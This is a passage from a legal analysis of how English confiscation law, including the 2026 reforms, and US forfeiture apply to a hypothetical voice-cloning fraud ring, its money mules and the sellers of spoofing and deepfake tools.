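| Defendant | What passed through the defendant's hands | What the defendant received | Decision on appeal | Nearest job in a voice-cloning ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allpress, a cash courier | £156,000 of drug money | £3,600 plus expenses | The cash was not her benefit | Courier who collects banknotes from victims |
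| Casal, a director of a money transfer business | Nearly £10 million in cash | £66,148 in wages and disbursements | The cash was not his benefit | Courier working for a professional launderer |
| Sivaraman, a salaried service station manager | Fuel on which £128,000 of tax was unpaid | £15,000 | The full £128,000 was not his benefit | Caller or technician on a wage |
| Anderson, a pilot who flew in illegal immigrants | His group charged £30,000 | Unclear | Benefit from the flights cut to £10,000, a third share | Member whose share nobody can prove |
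| Morris, a solicitor | About £8 million through his firm's client account | Not relevant to the decision | The full sum was his benefit | Mule or launderer who uses an account |

Morris lost because money in a bank account is legally different from cash in a bag. The courier holds banknotes that belong to someone else, whereas a bank owes the balance of an account to the account holder. In *Sharma v Regina* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that a sole signatory obtains the money paid in, and that passing it on to others does not reduce the benefit. The LCCSA's *R v Pauline Flora McIlravey* (2011), a case note from an association of London criminal solicitors, reports the same result for a person with legal ownership and practical control of the money.

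Control of an account matters as well as the name on it. Another of the association's notes, *R v Colin Charles Frost* (2009), describes a defendant who did not have absolute control of the account that received overpaid VAT. The court found that he had never acquired an interest in it, so he had not benefited from the payments. A mule who handed over the bank card, the password and the phone that received the security codes might make a similar argument. But the account would still be in the mule's name, and the bank would have owed the mule the money.

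Before the 2026 reform, these rules meant that a courier who collected £300,000 in cash from victims' doorsteps might have a benefit of a few hundred pounds, while a mule who received the same amount by bank transfer and forwarded it that afternoon had a benefit of £300,000.

### Joint benefit and the ban on collecting twice

If A and B obtained the £2,000,000 jointly, each has a benefit of £2,000,000, not £1,000,000. The same would be true if there were three or ten organisers. Lord Bingham accepted in *May* that orders for the full sum against several defendants might sometimes be disproportionate.

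In *R v Ahmad* (2014), another case about VAT fraud, the Supreme Court held that a court can make an order for the whole joint benefit against each defendant, but the state cannot collect it more than once. Each order should therefore provide that the authorities will not enforce it to the extent that another defendant has already paid. If A pays £700,000 and an English court later convicts B, the state can collect no more than £1,300,000 of the joint benefit from B, even if the order against B is also for £2,000,000.

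C's order could also overlap with A's, since both cover money that passed through C's account. *Ahmad* concerned property that the defendants obtained together, whereas C obtained the £315,000 separately. But under the reasoning in *Ahmad*, it would still be hard to justify taking the same victims' money from both A and C.

While B stays abroad, A may have to pay for B's half of the takings. The Law Commission wanted courts to divide the benefit between defendants. In its 2023 response, the government refused to make this the normal rule. Investigators would have to establish who did what and where all the money went, which often only the defendants know, and the government also feared delays for victims. It pointed out that courts can already find separate benefits, as the Court of Appeal did for Anderson. It accepted a smaller change, requiring defendants to say early on if they had shared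 the money with someone else.

The government's reply is persuasive when fraudsters keep silent. If A were automatically assigned a half share, A could halve the debt by blaming an absent partner whom nobody could question. The reply is less persuasive when blockchain records clearly show £900,000 going to a wallet that only B has ever used. A still owes the full sum because the two controlled it together beforehand, even though there is evidence of who ended up with it.

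### Why the cost of the AI does not count

The £200,000 that the ring spent on software, callers and mules does not reduce A's benefit. In *R v Waya* (2012), the Supreme Court rejected deducting the costs of a crime because this would treat the offending as a legitimate business. Deducting them would also often be impractical, because a fraudster's accounts are often missing or false.

The court does not have to work out how much of the money came from using AI, since everything the victims paid because of the fraud counts. If some callers used cloned voices and others were good mimics, the prosecutor can add up all the payments. Under section 76, property counts even if the defendant obtained it partly in connection with something other than the fraud, so a defendant could not reduce the total by arguing that half the victims would have paid after an ordinary phone call.

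In *Waya*, the majority of the Supreme Court also held that a confiscation order must be proportionate to the aim of removing the proceeds of crime, because the European Convention on Human Rights protects property. If a defendant has already repaid the victim in full, an order to pay the same sum again would normally be disproportionate. Waya bought a London flat for £775,000, using £310,000 of his own money and a £465,000 loan that he got by lying about his job and income. The flat rose greatly in value. The Crown Court ordered him to pay £1.54 million, the Court of Appeal reduced this to £1.11 million, and the Supreme Court reduced it to £392,400. Parliament added a proportionality test to section 6 of the Act in 2015.

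A proportionate order can still be far larger than the offender's profit. Offender A cannot use *Waya* to reduce the £2,000,000 to the £900,000 that A kept, but could use it to seek a reduction if the ring had already returned £400,000 to victims.

The 2026 Act would have the court leave out of the benefit any money that the defendant has returned to victims or that the police have seized, but the government has not yet brought this provision into force. According to 7BR's note, such money still counts until the provision is in force. Defendants who have repaid their victims must therefore rely on proportionality to avoid paying twice.

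### Putting a value on it

For cash or a bank transfer, the value is the sum obtained, adjusted for inflation up to the confiscation hearing. Cryptoassets are harder to value because their prices change. The court takes the higher of the property's value when the defendant obtained it, adjusted for inflation, and the present value of the property or whatever now represents it. If a victim sent bitcoin worth £10,000 and the fraudster still holds it when it is worth £25,000, the benefit is £25,000. If the bitcoin has fallen in value to £4,000, the benefit is still at least £10,000.

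Since 29 June 2026, property that the defendant has sold has been valued at the sale price or the market value just before the sale, whichever is higher, adjusted for inflation. On the wording of the new rule, a fraudster who received £10,000 of bitcoin and sold it for its market price of £6,000 has a benefit of £6,000, although the victim lost £10,000. It is unclear whether exchanging bitcoin for a stablecoin counts as a sale, which could matter a great deal in a ring that converts everything within minutes.

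Two more rules deal with property bought partly with criminal money. In general only the criminal share counts. For a home bought with a fraudulently obtained mortgage, the court uses a formula:

benefit = (loan ÷ purchase price) × increase in the home's value

If a borrower uses a deepfake to pass a lender's identity check and borrows 75% of the price of a home that then rises in value by £100,000, the benefit is 75% of the increase, or £75,000. The loan does not count because the lender's money goes straight to the seller and the borrower never controls it. According to the explanatory notes, both rules codify case law.

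### Money mules after June 2026

Before the reform, C's benefit was £315,000. C was the sole holder of the account, so under *Sharma* everything paid into it counted, even though C sent £300,000 on to A and B.

The new section 76(8) allows the court to reduce the figure to whatever it believes is just, including zero. Two conditions apply:

- The defendant must have held the property temporarily or have intended to have only limited power to control or dispose of it. The power also covers a defendant who has merely kept property they already had, which the court can now treat as obtaining it.
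- The court must believe that counting the full value would be unjust.

C held the £300,000 only briefly and on behalf of A and B, so it meets the first condition. If the judge accepts that counting it would be unjust, that part of the benefit can fall to zero. The £15,000 is different because C kept it. A just benefit figure would probably be £15,000, about a twentieth of the old figure.

| | Before 29 June 2026 | Since 29 June 2026 |
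|---|---|---|
| A's benefit, without the presumptions | £2,000,000 | £2,000,000 |
| C's benefit, without the presumptions | £315,000 | Probably £15,000 if the judge uses the new power; otherwise £315,000 |

Skudra (2026), in *Change to the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, notes that the amendments apply to every confiscation hearing from 29 June, whenever the offence took place, with no general saving for older cases. Two mules who lent their accounts to the same ring on the same day could therefore have very different benefits if one had a hearing in early June and the other in July. Parliament also removed the two-year limit on postponing confiscation, so some older cases may still be waiting for a hearing.

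The UK government's *Circular 006/2026* (2026) gives the example of a person "coaxed" into letting a criminal gang use their account, but the statute does not require coaxing. A student whom a gang tricked with a fake job advertisement has an obvious claim to a reduction. A mule who opened five accounts and negotiated a percentage also held the money temporarily, but a judge would be more likely to think the full figure just. The new principal objective of depriving defendants of their benefit does not determine whether the judge should reduce the figure, because the judge is still deciding how large the benefit is.

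The Law Commission had proposed a bigger change, a two-stage test in which the court would first consider what the defendant had gained and then whether the defendant had only limited power over it. The government doubted that "gain" would differ in practice from "obtain" and preferred to adjust the existing law. It also thought complaints about unrealistic benefit figures applied more to the early years of the Act than to current practice. But it accepted that practitioners and courts had needed "inventive but complex ways" to reach just results, which suggests that the old rule was still causing problems.

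The benefit figure matters even if C has no savings, because if C later acquires assets, the prosecutor can seek more, even years afterwards, up to the full benefit. A benefit of £315,000 could affect a 20-year-old mule for most of their working life, whereas someone on an ordinary wage could pay off £15,000.

### The American calculation

The US federal civil forfeiture statute, which prosecutors also use in criminal fraud cases, defines proceeds differently depending on the offence. For illegal goods and services, unlawful activities, and telemarketing or health care fraud, proceeds are everything the offender took in, without deducting costs. An offender who sold lawful goods or services illegally can deduct the direct costs of providing them, if they can prove those costs, but not overheads or income tax.

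A ring that poses as its victims' children sells nothing, so the gross rule would very probably apply and the total would be the same as in England. The net rule might help a company that used a celebrity deepfake to advertise a real product and then delivered it. The company could argue for deducting the cost of the goods, though probably not the cost of the deepfake.

Deciding who owes the total is harder. American courts used to hold conspirators jointly and severally liable for it, so the government could demand the full sum from any of them. In *Honeycutt v. United States* (2017), the Supreme Court rejected this for drug offences. Terry Honeycutt managed sales at his brother's hardware store, which sold large quantities of an iodine product that people used to make methamphetamine. His brother gave up $200,000 of the store's roughly $270,000 profit from the product, and the government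 sought the rest from Terry, who had no stake in the store. The Court held that the drug forfeiture statute covers only property that the defendant personally obtained.

The Court illustrated this with a farmer who earns $3 million from marijuana and pays a student $300 a month to deliver it. Under joint liability, the student would owe $3 million after earning $3,600 in a year. The Court added that the farmer obtains the money even if buyers pay it to the student first. Lord Bingham's remarks in *May* about couriers and people who direct payments lead to much the same results.

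Lower courts disagree about whether *Honeycutt* applies to fraud. The drug statute refers to proceeds that the person obtained. The provision prosecutors generally use for wire fraud covers property traceable to the offence and does not mention who obtained it. Relying partly on this difference, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio and Tennessee held in *United States v. Sexton* (2018) that courts can still impose joint liability in fraud cases, and the court that covers Missouri and neighbouring states agreed in *United States v. Peithman* (2019). The courts that cover Pennsylvania and California took the opposite view in *United States v. Gjeli* (2017) and *United States v. Thompson* (2021). They read *Honeycutt* as resting on the principle that forfeiture should take tainted property from the person who acquired it, and thought this principle did not depend on the drug statute's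 wording.

Voice cloning by phone may sometimes fall under a separate provision on telemarketing fraud. Its wording is much closer to the drug statute's because it refers to the gross proceeds the defendant obtained. The provision would fit a fake investment campaign. It fits less clearly when a caller poses as the victim's daughter in trouble, though the definition of telemarketing does include campaigns that induce gifts of money.

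Even where *Honeycutt* applies, A might owe more than £900,000. In *United States v. Cingari* (2020), the appeals court that covers Florida upheld joint liability for a married couple who ran a fraudulent immigration business together, because both had obtained the proceeds. A prosecutor could argue that A and B also both obtained the proceeds, since they controlled the victims' money together before dividing it.

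The disagreement between the courts matters most to C. In England, C's benefit could not exceed the £315,000 that reached the account unless the court applied the lifestyle presumptions. If a jury convicted C of joining the wire fraud conspiracy, a court that follows *Sexton* could enter a judgment against C for the whole £2,000,000, or as much of it as C could reasonably have foreseen. C's main protection would then be the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines, which allows a court to reduce a forfeiture that is grossly disproportionate to the offence.

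## Deciding how much the offender must pay, and from which assets

Organiser A obtained £2,000,000 but may not have to pay that much, because section 7 of the 2002 Act sets the sum at the lower of the benefit and the available amount.

The court starts from the benefit and lowers the figure only if the defendant shows that the available amount is smaller. A defendant who refuses to disclose their finances can therefore end up owing the whole benefit.

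If the available amount is zero, the court orders payment of a nominal sum, such as £1, so that the order can be increased later. The Law Commission worried that nominal orders make the public think crime pays. It recommended that judges check that the defendant understands both the benefit figure and the available amount, and knows that the prosecutor may seek the difference.

### Property and tainted gifts

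The available amount begins with everything the defendant owns when the court makes the order, at that day's market value. Savings from wages count, as do pensions, shares, cars and cryptoassets.

The available amount includes the defendant's share of a home's value after the mortgage is deducted. A owns a flat worth £350,000, bought with wages, and has a £200,000 mortgage, so the flat adds £150,000. If A's partner had paid half the deposit, the judge might first have to decide how much of the flat belonged to the partner. Unpaid earlier fines reduce the available amount, but credit card bills and other ordinary debts do not, so an insolvent defendant can still have a large available amount.

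The court then adds tainted gifts. A month after the ring stopped, A gave a sister a £40,000 car, also bought with wages. The gift is tainted because A made it after the offence, and the car's lawful origin makes no difference. Without this rule, fraudsters could give everything to relatives before the hearing and live off them afterwards.

A cheap sale counts as a partial gift:

share given away = (value at the sale − price paid) ÷ value at the sale

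If the sister had paid £10,000, A would have given away three quarters of the car. The court uses the higher of the gift's present value and its value when the defendant made it, adjusted for inflation. A therefore owes £40,000 for the car even if it would now sell for £30,000.

If the court finds that the offender has a criminal lifestyle, it can also count gifts from the six years before the proceedings began. Otherwise, which gifts count depends on the date of the earliest offence. Until 29 June 2026, the Act covered gifts made after the date of the offence, which arguably left out a fraudster who passed the money to a relative the same day. The Home Office's *Crime and Policing Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) present the new wording as a way to include same-day transfers, which are likely when fraud proceeds move within hours.

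Binns argues that the rules on tainted gifts too often cause injustice because judges have so little discretion. A cannot force the sister to give the car back but still owes its value. A court-appointed receiver can take property from the sister, up to the present value of the gift, so she may lose the car even if she did nothing wrong. Parliament did not soften this in 2026, and the new principal objective in section 5A expressly treats tainted gifts as part of the defendant's means.

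### Hidden property

Judges counted hidden property long before the Act mentioned it. If a defendant's known assets were worth less than the benefit and the defendant could not explain why, the judge could treat the whole difference as hidden. In *R v Barnham* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that the prosecutor did not need to produce initial evidence of hidden assets. The court qualified this approach in *R v McIntosh* (2011), holding that a judge who disbelieves a defendant's account may still accept that the defendant has assets worth less than the benefit.

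Section 9A, in force since 29 June 2026, puts the practice into statute. It applies if the benefit exceeds the value of the defendant's known property and tainted gifts, and at least part of the gap exists because the defendant, or someone acting for the defendant, has hidden property. The judge must decide how much the hidden property is worth and consider other explanations for the gap, such as money the defendant has spent or assets that have lost value.

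7BR sees the section as a codification of existing practice. The UK government circular similarly says that courts can treat "any unexplained difference" as hidden property. The section requires slightly more, because the judge must value the hidden property, not simply subtract one figure from another. It is also more favourable to defendants than the Law Commission's proposal, under which judges would consider spending that had more likely than not come out of the benefit. The Act also includes spending that "may have been" made from it.

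A's benefit exceeds the known property and the gift by £1,750,000, so the judge considers where the £2,000,000 went. The ring spent £200,000 on costs, blockchain records show that B received £900,000, and A kept the remaining £900,000. Investigators have traced £60,000 of A's share to cryptoassets that A still holds, and bank statements show that A spent £340,000 on rent, travel and restaurants. A claims to have gambled away the other £500,000 but cannot name a casino or a betting account, so the judge concludes that A has hidden it.

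### What A must pay

The table compares A's order with what object-based confiscation could take and with what the authorities can realistically collect.

| Asset | Counted in the confiscation order | Object-based confiscation | Realistically collectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equity in the flat, bought with wages | £150,000 | £0 | Up to £150,000, before the costs of sale |
| Traced cryptoassets | £60,000 | £60,000 | £60,000 if the price holds and the authorities control the coins |
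| Car given to the sister, bought with wages | £40,000 | £0 | About £30,000 |
| Hidden property | £500,000 | £0 | Nothing unless A pays or investigators find it |
| Total | £750,000 | £60,000 | About £240,000 |

The order is for £750,000 because this is less than the benefit. It is more than twelve times what object-based confiscation would take, but nobody has found two thirds of it. The more certain advantage of the value-based order is about £180,000 from the flat and the car.

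A's order is large for a fraud case. The Home Office's *Proceeds of crime denied* (2026) records 552 confiscation orders for fraud in England, Wales and Northern Ireland in the year to March 2026, worth £129.9 million in total. The average is about £235,000, but one order, apparently for £64 million, accounts for almost half of the total.

A and the prosecutor might agree on the figure instead of disputing it at a hearing. Since June 2026 the court has been able to direct them to hold an early resolution meeting, and the judge can make an order for the amount they agree. The court can also require anyone with a possible interest in the property to attend, such as a partner who owns part of the flat. The Law Commission argued in its consultation that defendants who have a say in the figure are likely to receive more realistic orders. But a defendant who is hiding money has a reason to settle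 quickly for a low figure.

### Cryptoassets that only the defendant can move

Suppose A's £500,000 is in cryptoassets in an unhosted wallet, and only A knows the private key, the secret code needed to move them. If investigators can prove that the wallet is A's, the coins are valued like ordinary property, at that day's market price. If they cannot identify the wallet, the judge must estimate its value under section 9A from what A received and spent. In both cases, the authorities usually need the key to take the coins.

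Investigators may find the key on a device or on a piece of paper. Otherwise the court has to put pressure on A. When it makes a confiscation order, the Crown Court can also make a compliance order, which requires or forbids certain actions so that the defendant pays. It could order A to transfer the coins to a police wallet. Disobeying would be contempt of court, although A may prefer a short prison sentence to losing £500,000.

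A defendant may also say that the key is lost. If this is true, the coins are worthless to the defendant and a fair order should leave them out. Blockchain records can sometimes disprove the claim, because the coins can't move unless somebody has the key. If the coins don't move, that proves little, since a patient fraudster would also leave them alone. Section 9A gives only examples of other explanations, so a lost key could also count, but the defendant would need to persuade the judge.

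The court fixes the debt in pounds, so price changes raise a separate problem. Suppose A's traced cryptoassets fall from £60,000 to £40,000 between the order and their sale. A still owes £750,000 and must find the missing £20,000 elsewhere. If the cryptoassets instead rise to £90,000, the extra £30,000 belongs to A, but the prosecutor can ask the court to increase the order. The authorities would limit the risk on both sides by selling soon after the order.

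A new provision, section 21A, deals with some losses of this kind. If property that counted towards the benefit has since sold for less than the court's valuation, the prosecutor, a receiver or a court officer can ask for a lower benefit figure. A's benefit would fall from £2,000,000 to £1,980,000, but A would still have to pay £750,000, because the court reduces the sum payable only if it exceeds the new benefit. A would have to apply under another section for a reduction on the ground that the available amount is now too small to cover the order.

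### Whether the hidden money is really there

The Law Commission promised to limit "unrealistic orders that can never be paid back" when it announced its final report in *New reforms to recover millions more from the proceeds of crime*. It argued that realistic orders are fairer to defendants and easier to enforce, since people are more likely to co-operate if they can pay.

The unpaid debt gives this argument some support. *Recommended reform to confiscation orders*, a note from the barristers at Doughty Street Chambers, puts the total at £2.35 billion in March 2021. The courts service thought it could recover £143 million of that, about 6%. The debt has since reached £2.8 billion, of which £207 million is considered recoverable, according to *Targeting the "untouchables"* (2025), a report by the anti-corruption charity Spotlight on Corruption. More than £1.3 billion of the debt is interest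 on old orders aimed at hidden assets.

A debt can be uncollectable because the assets never existed or because the defendant hid them well, and the figures do not separate these cases. Interest added to the original orders also makes the problem look larger.

The prosecutors' argument is the one the Court of Appeal accepted in *Barnham*. Like the criminal lifestyle presumptions, it rests on the defendant knowing more than the prosecutor. If prosecutors had to locate hidden assets before a court could count them, the fraudsters who hid their money best would get the most lenient orders. A could put £500,000 in an anonymous wallet, sell the flat to pay a £250,000 order and still have the £500,000 after leaving prison.

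But if the judge is wrong and A really did gamble the money away, A owes £500,000 that A no longer has and may spend years in prison for not paying it. Gamblers do not always keep records, and someone who has just been convicted of fraud is unlikely to be believed. Binns therefore wanted courts to decide for themselves which assets are hidden, while still expecting the defendant to give some explanation.

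The principal objective in section 5A does not resolve the dispute, because it is limited to the defendant's means. The judge still has to decide whether A has the £500,000, since leaving it out would defeat the objective if A has it, and demanding it would exceed A's means if not. The objective does make it harder to defend an inflated order as extra punishment, since punishment is not part of it. According to Beynon, the Act previously gave guidance only on how courts and receivers should use certain powers, and making the confiscation order was not one of them.

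A lower order would not excuse A from the rest of the benefit. If the judge ordered £250,000 and investigators found the wallet five years later, the prosecutor could still claim its contents. Until then, however, the state would lose the threat of prison, which may be the only way to make A reveal the key. The case for a hidden-property finding is therefore strongest when there is positive evidence that A controls the money, such as transfers to new wallets or recent purchases of hardware for storing keys, and weaker when the only evidence is a missing receipt.

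### Default sentences and interest

When the Crown Court makes a confiscation order, it also sets a default sentence, the prison term the defendant faces for not paying. The maximum depends on the size of the order:

| Amount of the order | Maximum default sentence |
|---|---|
| £10,000 or less | 6 months |
| More than £10,000, up to £500,000 | 5 years |
| More than £500,000, up to £1 million | 7 years |
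| More than £1 million | 14 years |

The finding of hidden property therefore increases A's debt and raises the maximum prison term from five years to seven. Without the finding, the order would be £250,000. If the judge had treated the whole gap as hidden property, the order would have been £2,000,000 and the maximum term fourteen years.

Judges often set prison terms for non-payment below the maximum. The Serious Fraud Office's *Proceeds of Crime*, a list of its recent cases, includes Timothy Schools, a solicitor who disguised some of the proceeds of a £100 million fraud as loans to his family. He must pay more than £1 million or face five more years in prison. David Ames, who defrauded thousands of timeshare investors, must pay about £283,000 or face up to three years on top of his twelve-year sentence.

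A default sentence starts after the defendant has served the sentence for the crime. The defendant usually serves half of it, but must serve all of it if the order exceeds £10 million. Serving it does not cancel the debt. The authorities can still take the defendant's property afterwards, but they cannot imprison them again for the same default.

Part payment shortens the term. Suppose the judge gives A a default sentence of five years, or 1,826 days, and the authorities collect £250,000 of the £750,000. The reduction is:

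(£250,000 ÷ £750,000) × (1,826 − 1) = 608 days, ignoring the fraction

That leaves 1,218 days, or about three years and four months. Since a part payment brings a proportionate reduction, A has some reason to hand over the flat even if A never reveals the wallet.

Interest also puts pressure on defendants to pay. The Home Office's *User guide to asset recovery statistics* explains that they usually have six months to pay, after which interest accrues on the balance. The rate is the same as for civil court judgments, which has long been 8% a year. On £500,000 that is £40,000 a year, so A's unpaid debt would double in twelve and a half years. If A has no hidden money, most of this interest will never be collected, which helps to explain Spotlight on Corruption's figure.

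### Changing the order later

Under section 22 of the 2002 Act, the prosecutor can ask the court at any time to increase the order if the available amount has grown. The new assets can come from lawful sources, such as an inheritance or savings from a job after prison, but the court decides how much of an increase is just. The total cannot exceed the benefit, adjusted for inflation. A could therefore owe up to £1,250,000 on top of the original £750,000.

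These applications can come many years after conviction. In June 2026, the Serious Fraud Office obtained another £491,967.97 from Alan Gardner, 17 years after his conviction for an investment fraud against British expatriates in Jakarta. He had already paid £186,151.16. That month, it also obtained an additional £96,000 order against Steven Murphy, who was convicted in 2011 over a fraud that used high-pressure phone sales.

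The prosecutor can also ask for a higher benefit figure if new evidence appears, but generally only within six years of the conviction. If investigators discover in 2028 that A's ring had defrauded another group of victims, this could raise the maximum A might later have to pay.

A defendant can apply for a reduction if the available amount is too small to pay the order. This works for a flat that sold for less than expected. It rarely works for hidden property, because the court will not let the defendant use the application to reopen the original finding. The Court of Appeal applied this principle in *Gokal v Serious Fraud Office* (2001), where the defendant had been convicted of fraud connected with the collapse of the bank BCCI. A could not therefore get a reduction by repeating the same story about gambling, and would have to appeal against the order or say what had happened to the hidden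 money. An innocent explanation is much more useful at the confiscation hearing than afterwards.

### Changes that are not yet in force

Several parts of the 2026 reform still have no starting date, including a change to the rule on the burden of proof. Under the new rule, the court will use the lower available amount if the defendant proves it or if "the court is otherwise satisfied" of it. If A stays silent, the judge could then rely on the prosecutor's own blockchain evidence that £900,000 went to B, so silence would be less risky for A than it is under the present wording.

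Another change will require an enforcement plan if there are reasonable grounds to believe the defendant might not pay. The plan will contain draft orders, such as one for the sale of A's flat, and the court will fix a hearing for the first available date after the deadline. The Crown Court will be able to enforce its own orders, which magistrates' courts do now. It will also be able to demand information about the defendant's finances or appoint an adviser, with their consent, to help the defendant pay. 7BR expects better supervision of payments but more work for the Crown Court.

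Provisional discharge will let the Crown Court suspend a confiscation order that is at least two years old when there is little prospect of collecting more. The court will consider how much the defendant has paid, how much of the balance is interest, and whether any reasonable enforcement steps remain. No interest will accrue during the suspension, but the court can revive the order if, for example, investigators find the defendant's cryptocurrency wallet. Defendants cannot apply for provisional discharge, but the court can act on its own initiative.

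The Home Office justifies the power to discharge orders on the ground that taxpayers pay for endless enforcement. 7BR doubts that it will add much to the existing powers to vary orders, because a discharge can last indefinitely and the prosecutor can ask the court to reverse it at any time. But for someone whose hidden assets never existed, ending the interest and the threat of prison would be a substantial change, even if the court did not declare the original finding wrong.

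### American money judgments and substitute assets

US federal courts avoid the argument over hidden property because a money judgment does not depend on what the defendant owns. In *United States v. Casey* (2006), the trial judge refused to enter a $7,000 judgment against a drug dealer who had no assets. The Ninth Circuit reversed, reasoning that forfeiture depends on how much the offender received. A US federal court could therefore enter a judgment against A for the whole £2,000,000, or for a smaller share where *Honeycutt* limits liability, without deciding whether A has a secret wallet.

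To collect from lawful property, the government has to use the rules on substitute assets. It must show that, because of something the defendant did, the original proceeds meet at least one of these conditions:

- Investigators cannot find them despite reasonable efforts.
- The defendant has transferred or sold them to someone else.
- They are outside the court's jurisdiction.
- They have lost much of their value.
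- They are mixed with other property and hard to separate.

In *United States v. Nejad* (2019), the same appeals court confirmed that the government must satisfy this test before it uses a money judgment to take untainted property. This would not be difficult in A's case, since A has spent or hidden most of the money. The court could add the flat to the forfeiture order, and if A bought another house ten years later, it could add that too. It would not have to recalculate the available amount, which section 22 requires.

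The sister's car is harder to confiscate. If A had bought it with the victims' money, the government could usually take it from her, because American law treats the government's right to proceeds as dating from the crime. A buyer who paid for the car in good faith would be protected, but the sister received it as a gift. However, A bought this car with wages, and American courts disagree about whether the government's right to substitute property also dates from the crime. The English rule on tainted gifts is clearer but gives an innocent recipient less protection.

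American law also has no equivalent of the default sentence, so A could leave a forfeiture judgment unpaid without receiving an extra prison term for it. The government would have to wait for A to acquire something it could find, whereas an English court can use the threat of prison to try to make A reveal the wallet.

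## Reaching those who sell the tools, move the money or carry the advertisements

Offender A's confiscation order does not cover what other people earned from the ring's frauds. Someone sold A the voice-cloning software, and in an investment fraud someone would also have sold the ring advertising space. A court can also order these people to pay, but only after convicting them of an offence of their own, and only up to the value of what they obtained themselves.

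As of early December 2026, there appears to be no reported confiscation order against a seller of voice-cloning or face-swapping software for fraud. The closest comparison is iSpoof, a website that sold false caller identification.

### The iSpoof order of May 2026

iSpoof's subscribers could make their calls appear to come from a bank's phone number. They posed as bank staff, persuaded customers to reveal passwords and PINs, and emptied their accounts. A false number works much like a cloned voice, since both give the victim a reason to trust the caller.

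According to the Crown Prosecution Service's statement *Man jailed for role in running website involved in multi-million-pound fraud* (2023), Tejay Fletcher, a leading administrator of the site, pleaded guilty to making or supplying articles for use in fraud, encouraging or assisting an offence, and possessing and transferring criminal property. Prosecutors did not need to show he had called any victims. A judge jailed him for 13 years and four months.

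Griffiths (2026), in *'Britain's biggest fraudster' ordered to pay back just £400k*, reports that subscriptions cost from £150 to £5,000 a month, with an introductory offer of £10 for 20 minutes. The site had 59,000 users at its peak. At the confiscation hearing in May 2026, prosecutors put Fletcher's benefit at £3.5 million, but investigators could trace only £404,000 in assets. These included a Lamborghini worth about £150,000, held through a company he part-owned, and three minibuses he had given to a charity. The court treated the vehicles as tainted gifts, so the charity lost the minibuses even though it presumably knew nothing about the fraud. A further £70,000 in concealed assets was still outstanding, and Fletcher had three months to produce it or serve another 12 months in prison. The maximum for an order of this size is five years.

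Victims around the world lost more than £100 million, which gives these ratios:

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable assets as a share of benefit | £404,000 ÷ £3,500,000 | 11.5% |
| Benefit as a share of victims' losses | £3,500,000 ÷ £100,000,000 | At most 3.5% |
| Traceable assets as a share of victims' losses | £404,000 ÷ £100,000,000 | At most 0.4% |

Fletcher's order is very small compared with the £100 million victims lost, but he never had that money. His subscribers took it, and he received their subscription fees. On the reasoning in *Jennings*, a tool seller's benefit is therefore the fees received, not the victims' losses. The order covers only 11.5% of Fletcher's own benefit because investigators could find no more of it. The prosecutor can seek the other £3.1 million or so if he acquires more assets.

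The benefit figure rose after Fletcher's conviction. In 2023 the CPS said that iSpoof had paid 112.6 bitcoin, about £3.2 million, to Fletcher and others, and that his own share was at least £1.3 million. The later figure is much closer to the total than to his share. The prosecution may have treated the subscriptions as joint benefit, or relied on the criminal lifestyle presumptions, which a conviction for transferring criminal property triggers. Inflation and a higher bitcoin price could also have raised the figure.

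A seller's fees are easier to establish than the harm done with the product. Police sent warnings to about 70,000 people, but only 4,785 victims reported losses to Action Fraud, the national reporting service. Their losses, which averaged £10,000, make up roughly the whole British total of £43 million, so the true total may be higher. The judge did not have to establish the true total to calculate Fletcher's benefit.

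### Sellers of software built for scams

Section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it an offence to make or supply an article knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intending that someone will use it for fraud. An "article" can be a computer program. A seller who markets live face-swapping software to scammers can therefore commit the offence even if no buyer defrauds anyone.

Suppose D sold A's ring its voice-cloning software for £20,000. D's benefit is £20,000, or 1% of the £2,000,000 the ring took. If D made the same sale to 50 rings, the benefit would be £1,000,000, even if the rings took £100 million between them. If D instead charged 5% of the takings, D would obtain £100,000 from A's ring alone. D would owe the whole £2,000,000 only if D had also controlled the victims' money jointly with A and B.

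Timmy Ijie sold software that helped fraudsters get past banks' security systems, charging about £600 a month in cryptoassets. The CPS's *IT fraudster imprisoned for selling £1 million of software* (2022) puts his sales at more than £1.3 million, to over 1,000 criminals in about eight months. Prosecutors could state the value of his sales even though they did not know how many victims there were or what they had lost.

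Ollie Holman, a student, sold 1,052 phishing kits that imitated the websites of 69 organisations. The CPS's *University student who sold phishing kits to fraudsters jailed* (2025) estimates the losses at £100 million or more, about the same as for iSpoof, and says that confiscation proceedings would follow his seven-year sentence. He kept supporting customers through his Telegram channel after his first arrest, so it would be hard for him to claim he did not know what they were doing with the kits.

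Technical support may be equally important evidence against sellers of deepfake software. *‘HELLO BOSS’*, from the technology news site 404 Media, describes a journalist's test of Haotian AI, a Chinese program that scammers use to change their faces on live video calls. The journalist's face appeared convincingly on someone else's body in a Microsoft Teams call. The software has earned its creators more than $4 million, according to the extract in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*. They probably built it on free open-source tools, so customers are largely paying for the support. If an English court convicted the creators, their benefit would be the full $4 million or so, however little the program cost to build.

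Prosecutors have brought at least one case close to this kind of selling. BTW Media reports that a Chinese court jailed four people in a case about using face-swapping to defeat facial recognition. Their offence was illegally handling more than 2,000 pieces of personal information, and they made a little over $15,000.

The nearest American case concerns still images. Yurii Nazarenko, a Ukrainian extradited from Romania, ran OnlyFake, a website that generated pictures of false passports and driving licences. Customers could use them to pass identity checks at banks and cryptoasset exchanges. Press reports described the service as AI-based, although the US Department of Justice's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty* does not mention AI. Nazarenko pleaded guilty in February 2026 and agreed to forfeit $1.2 million as the proceeds of the site. The forfeiture covers what customers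 paid OnlyFake, not anything they stole or laundered with the documents.

### A general-purpose voice company with a scammer for a customer

A company that makes voice-cloning software for audiobooks and dubbing is in a very different position. Suppose a scammer subscribes in January for £80 a month and pays with victims' money. At the end of April, a bank sends the company recordings of scam calls made from that account. The company does nothing until the end of September, when it closes the account. By then the company has received £720, of which £400 came after the warning.

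The company neither designed its software for fraud nor intended anyone to use it that way, so section 7 does not apply. After April, the company might commit the offence of encouraging or assisting a crime, but the prosecution would have to prove the company believed that the customer was going to commit fraud and that the service would help. The company could also argue that it had acted reasonably.

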